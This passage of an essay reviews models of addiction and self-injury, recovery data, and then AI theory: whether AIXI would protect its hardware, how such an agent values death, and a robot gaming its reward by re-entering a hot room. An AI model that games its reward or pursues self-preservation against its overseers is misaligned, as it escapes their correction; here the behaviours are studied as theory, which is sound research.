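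Because the baseline rises slowly, the value can become high before it stops rising. Dezfouli and colleagues simulated an animal that could either press a lever, which brought a shock and then cocaine, or freeze, which carried a small penalty. The shock deterred the animal after limited cocaine use but not after prolonged use. With an ordinary reward such as sugar, the shock always deterred it.

The higher baseline also lowers the value of everything else, and lowers it more the longer the wait. Suppose an animal can have a reward of 5 after one step or 10 after five steps, and the baseline, *B*, is subtracted at each step. If *B* is 1, the later reward is worth 5 and the earlier one 4, so the animal should wait. If *B* rises to 1.5, the later reward is worth 2.5 and the earlier one 3.5, so it should take the earlier one. A person whose baseline had risen in this way might give up on a job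 or a recovery that is months away, even if they valued the outcome itself as much as anyone else.

Neither model explains why most animals stop taking a drug when doing so begins to hurt. A model can allow for this by giving individuals different surpluses or baselines, but researchers then need a way to measure these before the drug use begins. Redish, Jensen and Johnson (2008) took a broader view in *Addiction as vulnerabilities in the decision process*, treating addiction as a failure of decision-making that can arise from several weak points.

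### Reward as the body's return to balance

In the models so far, a reward simply has a certain size. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive its size from what the body needs. They describe the body by variables such as temperature and blood sugar, each of which has a *set point*, or ideal level. The animal's *drive* is its distance from these set points:

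drive = (|*s*₁ − *h*₁|^*n* + |*s*₂ − *h*₂|^*n* + …)^(1/*m*)

Each *h* is the current level of a variable, each *s* is its set point, and *n* and *m* determine how steeply the drive rises. The reward from an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it.

If *n* is 4 and *m* is 2, the drive for a single variable is the square of its distance from the set point. Suppose a mouthful of food raises the variable by one unit. An animal four units short of its set point gets a reward of 16 − 9, or 7. An animal one unit short gets a reward of 1, and one that is already full gets −1. This would explain why food loses value as an animal eats.

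Needs also affect one another in this formula. If the animal that is four units short of food is also four units short of water, the same mouthful is worth about 4.3 instead of 7.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal seeking this kind of reward will also keep its body as close to the set points as it can, as long as it discounts the future. Call the drive now *d*₀ and the later drives *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on. The discounted rewards then add up to

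*d*₀ − (1 − γ) × (*d*₁ + γ*d*₂ + γ²*d*₃ + …)

The animal can't change *d*₀, so it can get more reward only by keeping the later drives low. Without discounting, starving and then recovering wouldn't change its total reward, because it would gain as much reward while recovering as it had lost while starving.

Such an animal should not sacrifice its body for a reward unless something has gone wrong. It may misjudge how an outcome affects its body, as rats do when they rely on taste and work for saccharin. Or one of its set points may have moved. The theory has some support outside addiction. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies it to dopamine responses to salt, which depend on both taste and whether the animal needs sodium.

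### Cocaine as a need

Keramati, Durand and colleagues (2017), in *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder*, suggest that cocaine creates a growing need. Each dose quickly raises an internal variable towards its set point, which makes the dose rewarding. The variable probably depends on dopamine in the striatum. Each dose also raises the set point slightly, and the set point falls again when the animal stops getting cocaine.

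This fits experiments by Ahmed and Koob, in which rats with access to cocaine for one hour a day kept their intake low and stable, while the intake of rats with six hours a day rose to a level 200% higher. In the model, 23 hours without cocaine undo the effect of one hour with it, but 18 hours are not enough to undo the effect of six.

A growing need can outweigh a fixed penalty even if the prediction error works perfectly. With the same squared drive, suppose a dose moves the rat one unit closer to its set point and a shock carries a fixed penalty of 8. A rat three units below its set point gains 9 − 4, or 5, from a dose, so it refuses. If its set point rises by three units, the same dose is worth 36 − 25, or 11, and it accepts. The pain still limits how much cocaine it takes, because once the rat is less than 4.5 units short, the next dose would be worth less than 8 and it should stop.

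Real rats also cut down sharply when Ahmed paired cocaine with shocks. Both the one-hour and the six-hour rats did so within a single 45-minute session. But after the shocks ended, the six-hour rats returned to their earlier intake within one session, while the one-hour rats were still taking less after three. In the model, rats with a greater need are more likely to try the lever again and find that it is safe. Some apparent indifference to pain may therefore be a greater readiness to check whether the danger has passed.

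The model also made a correct new prediction about how rats respond to a drop in cocaine dose. Keramati and colleagues gave 21 rats a large dose per injection for an hour and then, without warning, one-eighth of that dose. Earlier models, in which rats just top up their cocaine level, predicted that the rats would then inject faster at a steady rate. The new model predicted a brief burst of injections first, because a rat expecting a large dose would let its level fall well below the set point and then have to catch up. The first two intervals between injections after the change were shorter than the later ones, as the new model predicted.

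The need is harder to verify. An animal with no deficit would gain nothing from its first dose, yet most laboratory animals learn to take cocaine. Keramati and colleagues suggest that life in a bare cage leaves them short of stimulation, which would fit the evidence that animals often take less of a drug when they have something else to do. But they acknowledge that the only objective way to measure this deficit is by the drug-taking it is supposed to explain.

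### Distress as a need

The same formula can describe relief from distress if we treat distress as another distance from a set point. Suppose a self-inflicted injury relieves one unit of distress and does two units of damage. With the same *n* and *m*, the injury lowers the drive of someone five units distressed from 25 to about 16.5, so it is rewarding. It raises the drive of someone one unit distressed from 1 to 4, so it is punishing. This matches reports that intense emotion typically comes before self-injury.

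In this example, distress gives the person a reason to accept the damage and also makes the damage matter less. Two units of damage would add 4 to the drive of a perfectly calm person, but only about 0.3 to that of someone five units distressed. This doesn't necessarily mean the injury hurts less, and people's own accounts give little support to the idea that agitation numbs the pain. The example shows only that the mathematics allows for self-injury. If any feeling can have a set point, the theory can explain almost any behaviour after the fact.

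There is better evidence that distress makes people choose drugs. Hogarth (2020), in *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect*, argues that people with an addiction choose a drug because they expect it to be worth having, especially when they feel bad. Stress, low mood and withdrawal all increase drug choice, and the effect is stronger in people who have psychiatric symptoms or use drugs to cope. On this account, the drug's expected value outweighs concern for the body. That balance can change within hours as mood changes, so someone who sincerely decides to stop in the morning may take the drug after a bad day.

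### Need, wanting or habit?

Hogarth's account does not explain why a drug becomes so valuable to the user. Ahmed and Koob (2005) argue in *Transition to drug addiction* that repeated use lowers the brain's capacity for reward, so the user increasingly takes the drug to escape feeling bad. This is the opponent-process theory in reverse, with pleasure setting off a reaction that feels bad. The model of cocaine as a growing need builds on the same idea. In both, a need created by the drug outweighs the inherited protection.

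The incentive-sensitisation theory, which Robinson and Berridge first published in 1993, explains the same behaviour without such a need. Robinson and Berridge (2024) argue in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that drugs make the brain's dopamine system lastingly more sensitive in some people, which increases their wanting but not their liking. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, model wanting as depending on both what the animal has learned about a signal and the state of its brain when it meets the signal again.

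Wanting can therefore grow even if learned value does not. Suppose the drug has a learned value of 1, which the brain multiplies by its current sensitivity. If sensitivity rises from 1 to 2.5, the drug outweighs a pain of 2, although the animal has learned nothing new about the drug. In Redish's model, the same change would take more than 100 doses.

A small, free injection of cocaine often makes rats that had stopped pressing a lever for the drug start again. Incentive sensitisation explains this easily, because the drug puts the brain in a state that increases wanting. It is harder to explain if rats take cocaine to meet a need, since the injection should partly satisfy that need. Keramati and colleagues therefore have to add that the feeling of being on cocaine acts as a signal that the lever works. This is plausible, because animals can learn to use a drug's effects as a signal, but it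 is a less direct explanation.

It is also unclear whether incentive sensitisation applies to all drugs. Some researchers argue that people and animals can seek opioids without the dopamine system at the centre of the theory. In *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, Robinson and Berridge (2026) disagree but accept that the matter is controversial.

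Habit would override the protection in a different way. *Dorsal Striatal Circuits for Habits, Compulsions and Addictions* defines a habit as an action that continues even when its outcome is no longer desirable, because a situation or feeling sets it off. Someone who lights a cigarette out of habit doesn't weigh its value against the harm to their lungs, so habit comes closest to bypassing the protection. But a habit can't stop a shock from hurting, so it explains why an animal starts pressing better than it explains why the animal continues after being hurt.

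Researchers can test for habit by making a reward less valuable and seeing whether people still respond for it. *How cocaine addiction can change the brain*, from Science in the Classroom, describes an experiment in which people with cocaine addiction responded more often than others to signals for outcomes that had lost their value. But they also did worse on a control task in which the researchers told them which signals to ignore. They may have had more general trouble holding back a response, in which case the result doesn't show that habit was responsible.

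Tests that use drugs as the reward give less support to the habit explanation. *Relative expected value of drugs versus competing rewards* reviews experiments in which researchers made a drug less attractive to people by giving them plenty of it, spoiling its taste or showing them health warnings. People then chose the drug less often. They received nothing during the test, so they couldn't learn from its results and must have been using what they now expected the drug to be worth. In the four studies that examined severity, people with more severe dependence were no less responsive to the change.

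Keramati and colleagues also argue from the timing of doses that habit alone doesn't explain why rats keep taking cocaine. A rat pressing out of habit would be slow to notice that its need had changed, so it should alternate between taking too much cocaine and stopping for too long. Real rats space their doses regularly, even after their intake has risen. People with an addiction also often have to find money, a seller and somewhere to use the drug, which takes planning.

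*Does compulsion explain addiction?* argues that habit and deliberate choice depend on overlapping brain areas, so researchers should not treat them as two separate systems. It also notes that some studies, but not all, have found deliberate choice intact in people with an addiction. Ersche (2024), in *Defending and defining compulsive behaviour in addiction*, replies that the critics accept that drug habits exist but overlook similarities between addiction and obsessive-compulsive disorder. Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues (2025), in *Habitual Drug Intake Is Hard to Change*, have since restated the criticism.

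Both sides could be right about different parts of the same person's behaviour. A smoker may take the next cigarette from the packet without thinking, but decide to walk to a shop in the rain when the packet is empty. A health warning could prevent the trip to the shop even if it did nothing to stop the smoker reaching for the packet.

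## Does the protection return when the behaviour stops?

If learning had only outweighed the protection, it should work again once the balance of motives changed, whereas a protection that had been erased would still be missing after the behaviour stopped. In the Geneva mice, for example, shocks began to deter the animals that had persisted despite them after researchers weakened one connection in their brains.

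Recovery in people is harder to interpret. A heroin user may quit because the fear of arrest outweighs the desire for heroin, but that fear isn't an inherited protection like pain, hunger or disgust. Quitting shows that the drug had not taken permanent control of the person's behaviour. To show that an inherited protection has returned, researchers have to measure it directly, which they have done more for self-injury than for drugs.

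### Soldiers who left heroin behind in Vietnam

In 1971 two US congressmen returning from Vietnam claimed that 10–15% of American servicemen there were addicted to heroin. President Nixon's government feared a wave of addicted veterans and commissioned Lee Robins, a sociologist, to study the men after they came home. Her team drew a random sample of 450 enlisted men who returned that September, plus 450 who had tested positive for opiates (Hall and Weier, 2016, *Lee Robins' studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans*). The team interviewed 95% of them 8 to 12 months later and obtained urine samples from almost as many.

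In the random sample, 34% had used heroin in Vietnam, and about 20% had used opiates heavily enough to have withdrawal symptoms for two days or more. After coming home, 10% used heroin at all, and just under 1% of all the veterans became addicted again, which is about 5% of those who had been addicted in Vietnam. That is low compared with treated heroin users in the United States at the time, more than 90% of whom relapsed within a year. Heyman (2013) reports in *Quitting Drugs* that 88% of the men who had been addicted in Vietnam were in remission three years after their return and 96% after 24 years.

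Most of the veterans said they could easily get heroin where they lived, but a bag of 10% purity cost $20, while nearly pure heroin had cost about $6 a day in Vietnam. Injecting was the most efficient way to use the weaker heroin, but most of the men had only ever smoked or sniffed the drug. They told Robins that they avoided heroin because they feared addiction, damage to their health and arrest, and because their families and friends strongly disapproved.

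Fear for one's health is at least related to an inherited protection, but concerns about price, the police and family are not. Many of the men also turned to alcohol. Three years after their return, more than a third of the veterans had serious alcohol problems, which were especially common among those who had used heroin. Alcohol had been harder to get in Vietnam, so some men had probably used heroin as a substitute and then switched back.

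The veterans' recovery is therefore strong evidence that their addiction depended on their circumstances. It is weaker evidence about people who have injected heroin for years, because most of the soldiers had used it for less than a year and not every day.

### How many people recover from addiction?

Large surveys suggest that most people who become dependent on an illegal drug eventually stop being dependent. From three American surveys from the 1990s and early 2000s, Heyman calculated that 76%, 83% and 81% of people who had ever been dependent on drugs no longer were. He counted people as recovered if they had not met the criteria for dependence in the year before the interview. Some of them still used the drug, and some may have been dependent on another drug.

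The time this took varied greatly. Half of the people dependent on cocaine had recovered within 4 years, compared with 6 years for cannabis, 16 for alcohol and about 30 for cigarettes. Heyman found that a simple formula fits the figures. After *Y* years, the share who have recovered is

*A* × (1 − *e*^(−*rY*))

where *A* is the share who will ever recover and *r* sets the pace. For cocaine, *A* is 0.98 and *r* is 0.17, so about 16% of those still dependent recover each year, whether they have been dependent for two years or for twelve.

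This is some evidence against the idea that drugs gradually wear away a person's protections. If they did, people should become less likely to quit the longer they had been dependent. But few people in the surveys had been dependent on cocaine for decades, so the figures for long-term users are erratic. The people the drug had harmed most may also have died before anyone could interview them.

Smokers may recover slowly because the damage stays painless for so long. Heyman's formula fits smokers less well near the end of their lives, when more of them quit than it predicts. He suggests some were in hospital and could not smoke. Others may have quit because they finally felt ill.

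Critics have questioned the high recovery rates. Rudolf Moos and John Finney argued that a single interview can't give a reliable history of an addiction, and that people who have quit are more likely to take part. Wilson Compton and his colleagues pointed out that the later surveys left out prisoners, and estimated that drug dependence was about 25% more common than the surveys had found. Heyman replies that even if the surveys had missed that many people and none of them had quit, the recovery rate would fall only from about 80% to 64%. The true rate could be 20% only if the surveys had missed three people for every one they counted, or nearly 20 million Americans who were still addicted.

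His arithmetic answers the complaint about missing people, but not the complaint that some of those counted had never really been addicted. *Addiction as a brain disease revised* (Heilig, MacKillop and colleagues, 2021) cites a study in which people were asked twice, five years apart, whether they had *ever* been dependent on alcohol. Anyone who had recovered in between should still have answered yes. Among people recruited from treatment units, about 90% of women and 95% of men diagnosed at the first interview were diagnosed again at the second, compared with only about 30% of women and 65% of men in a sample from the general population. Some apparent recoveries in the surveys are probably errors of this kind, especially among people with mild problems.

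Heilig and colleagues also object that the analysis by drug omits opioids, for which the outlook is worse. Fewer than 30% of people with opioid addiction achieve stable abstinence over 10 to 30 years, and their death rate is about 15 times that of the general population. Studies that measure only recent use show better outcomes. *Patterns and Predictors of Heroin Use, Remission, and Psychiatric Health* followed Australians with heroin dependence and found that the share who had used heroin in the past month fell from 98.7% to 24.4% over 18 to 20 years, with no further improvement after year 11. In *Changes in opiate and stimulant use through 10 years*, heroin use among patients in treatment fell from 62% to 30% in the first year and to 16% by the tenth. A month without heroin is a much easier standard to meet than stable abstinence, because people who relapse repeatedly can meet it between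 relapses.

Relapse is common among people who seek treatment for addiction. *Addiction and the Brain-Disease Fallacy* cites an official American estimate of 40–60%, but argues that doctors form too bleak a view of addiction because they mostly see the hardest cases. Relapse suggests that a drug keeps its learned value through long periods without it, much as an old fear survives after an animal has learned to suppress it. People who recover may therefore have both the inherited protection and the learned attraction to the drug.

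### Why people quit

Heyman (2013), in *Addiction and Choice*, argues that people quit drugs for the same kinds of reasons that affect other big decisions. They worry about money and the law, and they want the respect of their children or parents. People who are married, better educated or better paid are more likely to quit. He concludes that addiction is a choice rather than a compulsion, though often a bad choice because a drug's benefits are immediate and its harms come later.

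Records from the American prison-hospital for heroin users at Lexington, Kentucky, show how much the threat of punishment can matter. *Treatment and Prevention of Opioid Use Disorder* reports that in 1943, 13% of voluntary patients were abstinent six months after leaving, compared with 27% of those whom a court had sent there as a condition of probation and 31% of those on parole. Voluntary patients often left before finishing treatment, so the threat of prison may not explain the whole difference.

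Heilig and colleagues argue that addiction is a brain disease, but they agree that people with an addiction can choose well much of the time. In their account, brain changes make harmful choices more likely but not inevitable. They cite a 1940 experiment in which chimpanzees normally chose a banana over morphine, but chose morphine if they were dependent on it and in withdrawal. Evidently the animals still valued food, but withdrawal temporarily made them value morphine more.

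The two sides disagree mainly about whether to call addiction a disease, which matters a great deal for treatment but less for whether learning can override inherited protection. On either view, most people with an addiction still have these protections, but they are outweighed. The main exceptions are smoking, which harms the body largely without causing pain, and stimulants, which also suppress hunger while they are in the body.

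### Paying people not to take drugs

In *contingency management*, a clinic rewards patients with money, vouchers or prizes when a test shows they have not taken drugs. If a drug had become irresistible, a few dollars a day should not affect whether patients take it.

*Contingency Management for Patients Receiving Medication for Opioid Use Disorder* (Bolívar, Klemperer and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 74 randomised trials with 10,444 patients who were taking medication such as methadone. In the trials that targeted illicit opioids, patients could earn an average of about $10 a day for abstaining. Rewards increased abstinence from opioids by 0.58 standard deviations, which means that about 72% of the patients offered rewards did better than the average patient who was not. For stimulants such as cocaine, the effect was 0.70 standard deviations. Larger rewards increased abstinence more.

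The effect largely disappears when the rewards stop. Bolívar and colleagues could calculate a later effect for seven of the trials, and it averaged 0.02, or practically nothing. But Ginley, Pfund and colleagues (2021), in *Long-Term Efficacy of Contingency Management Treatment Based on Objective Indicators of Abstinence*, found some lasting benefit in 23 trials that tested patients' urine up to a year after the rewards ended. Patients who had earned rewards had 1.22 times the odds of being abstinent, with a margin of error from 1.01 to 1.44.

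These results are compatible, because an odds ratio of 1.22 corresponds to an effect of about 0.11 standard deviations, which is within the margin of error that Bolívar and colleagues give for their estimate (−0.16 to 0.21). At that ratio, if 30% of the comparison patients were abstinent, about 34% of those who had earned rewards would be. Many of the comparison patients in Ginley's trials had received another effective treatment, so the benefit over no treatment may be larger. But most of the effect seems to depend on the rewards continuing.

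Even a temporary effect may save lives. The University of Michigan's *Fewer deaths seen among veterans in incentive-based drug recovery* reports a comparison of 1,481 American veterans who received contingency management for stimulant addiction with 1,481 similar veterans who did not. Within a year, 27 of the treated veterans and 46 of the untreated ones died. The researchers did not assign the treatment at random, so the veterans who received it may have been more motivated or had better care in other ways.

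A gift card can influence someone whom the risk of death has not, because the card comes soon after every clean drug test, while an overdose or heart failure is uncertain and may be years away. The rewards give people another reason not to use the drug. They don't seem to make the drug much less attractive or the body's warnings much stronger. If they did, more of the benefit would last after the rewards ended.

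### Does pain return after self-injury stops?

In the 15-year study mentioned earlier, *The Natural History of Self-Harm From Adolescence to Young Adulthood* (2012), Paul Moran and colleagues found that around 90% of those who had harmed themselves as adolescents reported no self-harm as young adults. Their definition of self-harm could include suicide attempts, so the figure may not apply exactly to non-suicidal self-injury.

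Since so many people stop injuring themselves, it is unlikely that self-injury usually destroys the motive to protect the body. Their recovery doesn't show whether their sensitivity to pain fell and then returned. Someone might stop because life has become less distressing, even if they feel pain no more strongly than they did while injuring themselves.

In 2009, Petra Ludäscher and colleagues measured pain sensitivity in people with borderline personality disorder. Patients who still injured themselves were less sensitive to pain than healthy people, while those who had stopped were closer to normal. In *Persistent antinociception through repeated self-injury in patients with borderline personality disorder* (2012), Magerl, Burkart and colleagues also found that the more recently patients had injured themselves, the less pain they felt. Scores on psychological questionnaires did not predict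 patients' pain sensitivity, so the severity of their illness is a less likely explanation. Magerl and colleagues suggest that repeated self-injury had dulled their pain.

These studies support the habituation hypothesis and suggest that the loss is at least partly reversible. But neither followed the same people from before they stopped to afterwards. People whose pain had remained sharper may have found it easier to stop, which would produce the same results. The year-long study by Kao and colleagues is a little more persuasive because it measured each person twice and found that pain thresholds and self-injury changed together to some extent.

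On this evidence, self-injury probably involves both weakening and outweighing, though the case for weakening is less secure.

### An app that trained aversion

If a weak aversion to self-injury allows people to start, strengthening it should help them stop. Joseph Franklin and colleagues tested this in *A Brief Mobile App Reduces Nonsuicidal and Suicidal Self-Injury* (2016), which reports three randomised trials with 114, 131 and 163 participants who had recently injured themselves. Their app was a matching game that paired images related to self-injury with unpleasant things, such as snakes, and words about the player with pleasant ones. The comparison groups played a version without these pairings.

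Over a month, the app reduced the most common kind of self-injury by 32–40% compared with the other version. In two of the three trials it also changed people's feelings as intended, and those whose feelings changed most tended to improve most. This supports the view that aversion is one of the barriers to self-injury, though people who were already improving might also have come to feel differently about self-injury.

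One month after the participants lost access to the app, the benefit had gone, as would be expected from ordinary learning. Outside the game, nothing unpleasant followed a thought of self-injury, so nothing reinforced the new association, while the distress and the relief that self-injury brought were as real as before. Longer training might have had a more lasting effect, but the trials did not test this.

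The aversion trained by the app faded without practice, whereas pain sensitivity seems to recover when people stop injuring themselves. If both findings hold up, the inherited protection has the advantage that the body maintains it without further training.

### A gene that makes drinking unpleasant

Some people inherit an extra protection against alcohol. The liver normally turns alcohol into acetaldehyde, which is toxic, and an enzyme called ALDH2 then turns the acetaldehyde into something harmless. A variant of the ALDH2 gene that is common in East Asia makes this enzyme work poorly. Acetaldehyde then builds up soon after a drink, and the person may flush, feel sick and have a racing heart while still drinking, rather than hours later as with a hangover.

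People with two copies of the variant hardly ever become alcoholics. One copy protects less, and how much it protects seems to depend on the drinker's society. Roughly 40% of Japanese people have one copy. In *Aldehyde Dehydrogenase Genotypes in Japanese Alcoholics* (1994), Susumu Higuchi and colleagues reported that 2.5% of Japanese alcoholics had one copy in 1979, 8% in 1986 and 13% in 1992. Having one copy was about 16 times as common in the general population as among alcoholics in 1979, but only about three times as common in 1992.

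A population's genes can't change that much in 13 years. Drinking had become a larger part of Japanese social and working life, so carriers probably had stronger reasons to drink despite feeling ill. A change in who sought treatment could explain part of the rise, but only if it affected carriers much more than other drinkers.

This is among the clearest human evidence that an inherited penalty can be outweighed, because the penalty stayed the same while its effect on behaviour shrank. A weaker reaction may also contribute, since some carriers who drink regularly come to flush less than they did at first, although acetaldehyde continues to harm them. Carriers who drink heavily have a much higher risk of oesophageal cancer than other heavy drinkers.

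### Disulfiram

Disulfiram, a drug for treating alcoholism, blocks the same enzyme and so makes drinking unpleasant for anyone who takes it. An important difference from the gene is that patients can stop taking the drug.

Richard Fuller and colleagues tested disulfiram in about 600 American veterans in *Disulfiram Treatment of Alcoholism* (1986). Some received a normal dose, some a dose too small to cause a reaction to alcohol, and some no disulfiram. After a year, the men on the normal dose were no more likely than the others to have avoided alcohol completely. Among the men who drank and completed all their interviews, those on the normal dose drank on fewer days. Only about a fifth of all the men took their treatment as prescribed, and these men were more likely to stay abstinent whichever treatment they received. Their motivation may therefore have mattered more than the drug.

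The trial may underestimate disulfiram, because much of the drug's effect comes from fear of the reaction. The men on the tiny dose did not know they could drink safely, so many probably had the same fear. Trials in which patients know what they are taking give better results, particularly when someone watches them swallow the tablet, though such trials can't separate the effect of the drug from that of the extra attention.

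Patients can escape disulfiram much as Brand's patients escaped their shocks, but not as quickly. Its effect can last for up to two weeks after the last tablet, because the body has to make new enzyme. Someone who takes it in the morning can't safely decide to drink after a bad day at work. They have to plan the drink days ahead, which gives the wish to drink time to pass. In the terms used for Brand's device, the tablets raise *e*, the effort of getting rid of the penalty, but only for patients who keep taking them. For carriers of the gene, *e* is practically unlimited, yet about one in eight of the alcoholics in Higuchi's 1992 sample were carriers. Some people will therefore go on drinking even when they can't switch the penalty off.

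## Do humans show that a learning agent would protect its own hardware?

Most people take reasonable care of their bodies, even those with quite mistaken ideas about how their minds work. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, takes this as a reason to expect that an artificial agent would learn to look after the computer it runs on. But pain helps people protect their bodies, and many people with an addiction know what is harming them and keep doing it.

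### AIXI and the anvil

Hutter's argument concerns AIXI, an agent he proposed in 2000 as a mathematical ideal of intelligence. No real computer could run it. At each step AIXI chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward. It considers every environment that a computer program could describe and gives simpler ones more weight. An environment whose shortest description is *K* bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−*K*). AIXI adjusts these weights as it observes more, and chooses the action it expects to bring the most reward in the long run.

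*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is running their mind. AIXI similarly assumes that nothing in its environment can change how it makes decisions. It can't easily drop this assumption, because no computer program can fully carry out AIXI's calculations, so none of the environments it considers can contain AIXI itself.

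This leads to the *anvil problem*. If someone could build AIXI and let it control a robot, it might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what happened. It would have no particular reason to think this more dangerous than dropping the anvil on any other box.

### What can an agent learn about its own death?

AIXI can represent death in one sense. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define death as the point after which the agent observes nothing and takes no actions. They note that AIXI's probabilities for what it will observe next can add up to less than 1, and interpret the shortfall as the probability of death. They prove that the agent then behaves as if death meant zero reward forever.

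Whether such an agent avoids death depends on the values its designers assign to rewards. Suppose it already knows its environment and can either die now or live for ten more steps with a reward of 0.5 at each. Living earns a total of 5 and death earns 0, so it lives. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, living earns −5 and it chooses death. Subtracting a constant from every reward normally doesn't change what an agent does, but here the reward for death stays at zero while the others fall. Designers can prevent this by setting a reward for death explicitly.

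Surviving also makes AIXI more confident that it is safe, whether or not it is. Suppose it starts by thinking that two worlds are equally likely, one with a 10% chance of death at every step and an otherwise identical one without that danger. After surviving 20 steps, it considers the safe world about eight times as likely as the dangerous one. If it is in the dangerous world, it will never observe the death that would prove it wrong. Martin and colleagues show that it may still expect death from actions it has not tried, so it doesn't necessarily become reckless.

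Animals can't learn from their own deaths either, but the pain of injuries they survive, such as a burned paw, gives them evidence about serious dangers.

### Did people manage without pain?

According to Cole Wyeth, who works on AIXI at the University of Waterloo, Hutter has always insisted that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its own hardware. People historically believed in an immaterial soul and mostly managed well, so a false theory of the mind need not stop an agent from looking after itself.

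One reply is that these people felt pain whatever they believed about their souls. Gwern Branwen, who wrote *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, raised a version of this objection with Wyeth. Humans are evidence that an agent can solve the anvil problem without pain only if humans have solved it without pain, and people born unable to feel pain often injure themselves severely.

Wyeth answered that AIXI could have an equivalent of pain. Engineers could fit its robot body with sensors that reduce its reward when damage is likely. They would not have to explain to AIXI what its body was, because AIXI could receive the signal long before understanding it and gradually learn what to avoid. He agreed that adding such sensors would be wise. Without them, engineers would have to keep AIXI from damaging itself until it had learned enough about the world. After that, he thought, a sufficiently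 intelligent agent that pursued its goals single-mindedly would protect itself even without pain.

The human cases support the need for early supervision, since Tanya began biting her fingers as a toddler, before she could have understood what she was losing. The cases give less support to the idea that understanding is enough later, because Brand's patients understood the danger and still disconnected their shocks to finish a task. Wyeth could fairly reply that these patients were not single-minded. AIXI would not risk a serious injury for a small immediate benefit unless its designers had made it care very little about the future. But this reply defends only AIXI, and an agent that people can build and train may turn out as impatient as Brand's patients.

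### Harmless tampering

Wyeth has also proposed a way for AIXI to learn that its hardware matters without feeling anything like pain. He and Hutter found that their disagreement was partly about what AIXI should conclude when something makes it take an action it would not have chosen.

Suppose AIXI controls a robot that gets a reward of 1 for pulling the left lever and nothing for pulling the right one. AIXI always chooses left. But engineers have put a probe in the robot's circuits, and when the probe is on, the arm pulls the wrong lever half the time.

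In the simplest version of AIXI, the agent remembers which lever the arm pulled. It sees that the right-hand lever gives no reward, which it already knew, and learns nothing about the probe. Wyeth compares this to taking over the controller after watching a friend play a video game badly, because you learn nothing about the game's rules from the friend's mistakes.

In Wyeth's version, AIXI ignores this record and works out what it would have chosen at each step. It finds that choosing left brings an average reward of 1 with the probe off and 0.5 with it on. If it can also see the arm, it can notice that the arm sometimes does something other than what it chose. After enough harmless tampering of this kind, it could infer that physical interference with one particular machine stops its choices from having their usual effects, and that an anvil would do so permanently. It would then have a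 reason to protect the machine, although it would never believe that the machine was making its choices.

Wyeth proves part of this. An agent whose actions are interfered with gets the same observations, with the same probabilities, as an agent acting freely in an environment that has the interference built in. AIXI can therefore learn about the probe as it learns about anything else. The argument from the probe to the anvil is informal. It assumes that someone has built a very good approximation of AIXI, and that engineers tamper with it before giving it powerful equipment.

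People have always had evidence of this kind. Alcohol, fever and blows to the head change what a person does, and even someone who believes in a soul can notice that head injuries impair thinking. This makes Hutter's comparison with humans more plausible, but it doesn't show how people would have fared if they had also lacked pain.

A more direct approach is to have the agent predict its own actions along with everything else. Wyeth and Hutter show that this can fail even in a world where each observation copies the agent's last action. If an adversary picks the actions, the agent may never learn to predict the copies reliably. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent's own choices would ever cause this failure. A standard correction to the agent's probabilities prevents it in any world without randomness. Another variant, reflective AIXI, can consider worlds that contain agents like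 itself, but it still assumes unlimited computing power.

### Pain as a check on planning

Branwen treats pain as one example of a common arrangement, in which a slow signal that reflects what matters constrains a faster but less reliable learner. A company can judge its decisions by internal measures such as its number of daily users, but if these don't lead to profits, it eventually goes bankrupt. Bankruptcy alone would be hopeless to learn from, because it is a single yes-or-no result for millions of decisions.

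*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* also describes 30 artificial agents that learned to play a capture-the-flag video game. They learned quickly within each match from points for things like attacks and flags. But an agent can score points and still lose, so a slower process replaced weak agents with altered copies of the winners.

Branwen uses an imaginary creature to explain why an animal needs such a check during its own life. The creature enjoys running across burning sand because it plans to reach water. If there is no water, nothing makes it reconsider, and it might run in circles until it was crippled. Curiosity would make this worse, because injuries produce new and surprising sensations. The creature needs a signal that stays unpleasant whatever it plans. If it could turn the signal off whenever a plan seemed good enough, it would get no warning when such a plan was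 wrong.

Pain is an odd example of a slow signal, because it evolved over many generations but arrives in a fraction of a second. It is also not entirely reliable. Chronic pain can continue long after an injury has healed, and smoking damages the lungs painlessly for years. The stronger part of the argument is that animals feel pain whether or not they approve of it.

Even so, addiction, self-stimulation and self-injury show that pain an agent can't switch off is not enough to ensure that it protects its body. Olds's rats crossed the electrified grid even though they could not switch it off. The woman who could not leave her stimulator alone knew that the device was acting on her brain and harming her, which is knowledge that AIXI lacks about itself. The anvil problem is about an agent that doesn't know it is destroying itself, so solving it would not have helped her.

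Self-injury poses a different problem, because relief from pain can become a reason to seek pain. The essay quotes a similar warning from the computer scientist Lenhart Schubert that a robot rewarded for escaping danger would look for danger to escape from. If a robot gets a reward of 1 for leaving an overheated room and no penalty for entering it, it can keep collecting reward by going in and out. A penalty of 1 for entering would cancel out the reward for leaving.

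### What genes supply

If pain isn't enough to make people protect themselves, other things they inherit may do so. Researchers disagree about what these are. In *New version of intro to brain like AGI safety*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the brain combines powerful learning with an inherited reward function, centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem. This function makes pain bad and eating when hungry good. In his view, all human desires, even the desire for justice, come from it directly or indirectly.

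Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, find support for this division in recent maps of the mouse brain. The cortex and other areas that do most of the learning have enormous numbers of cells but relatively few types. The hypothalamus and brainstem have many more types, as you would expect if each inherited drive or reflex needs its own circuit. But these areas also control breathing and swallowing, so the number of cell types doesn't show how many of them provide reward.

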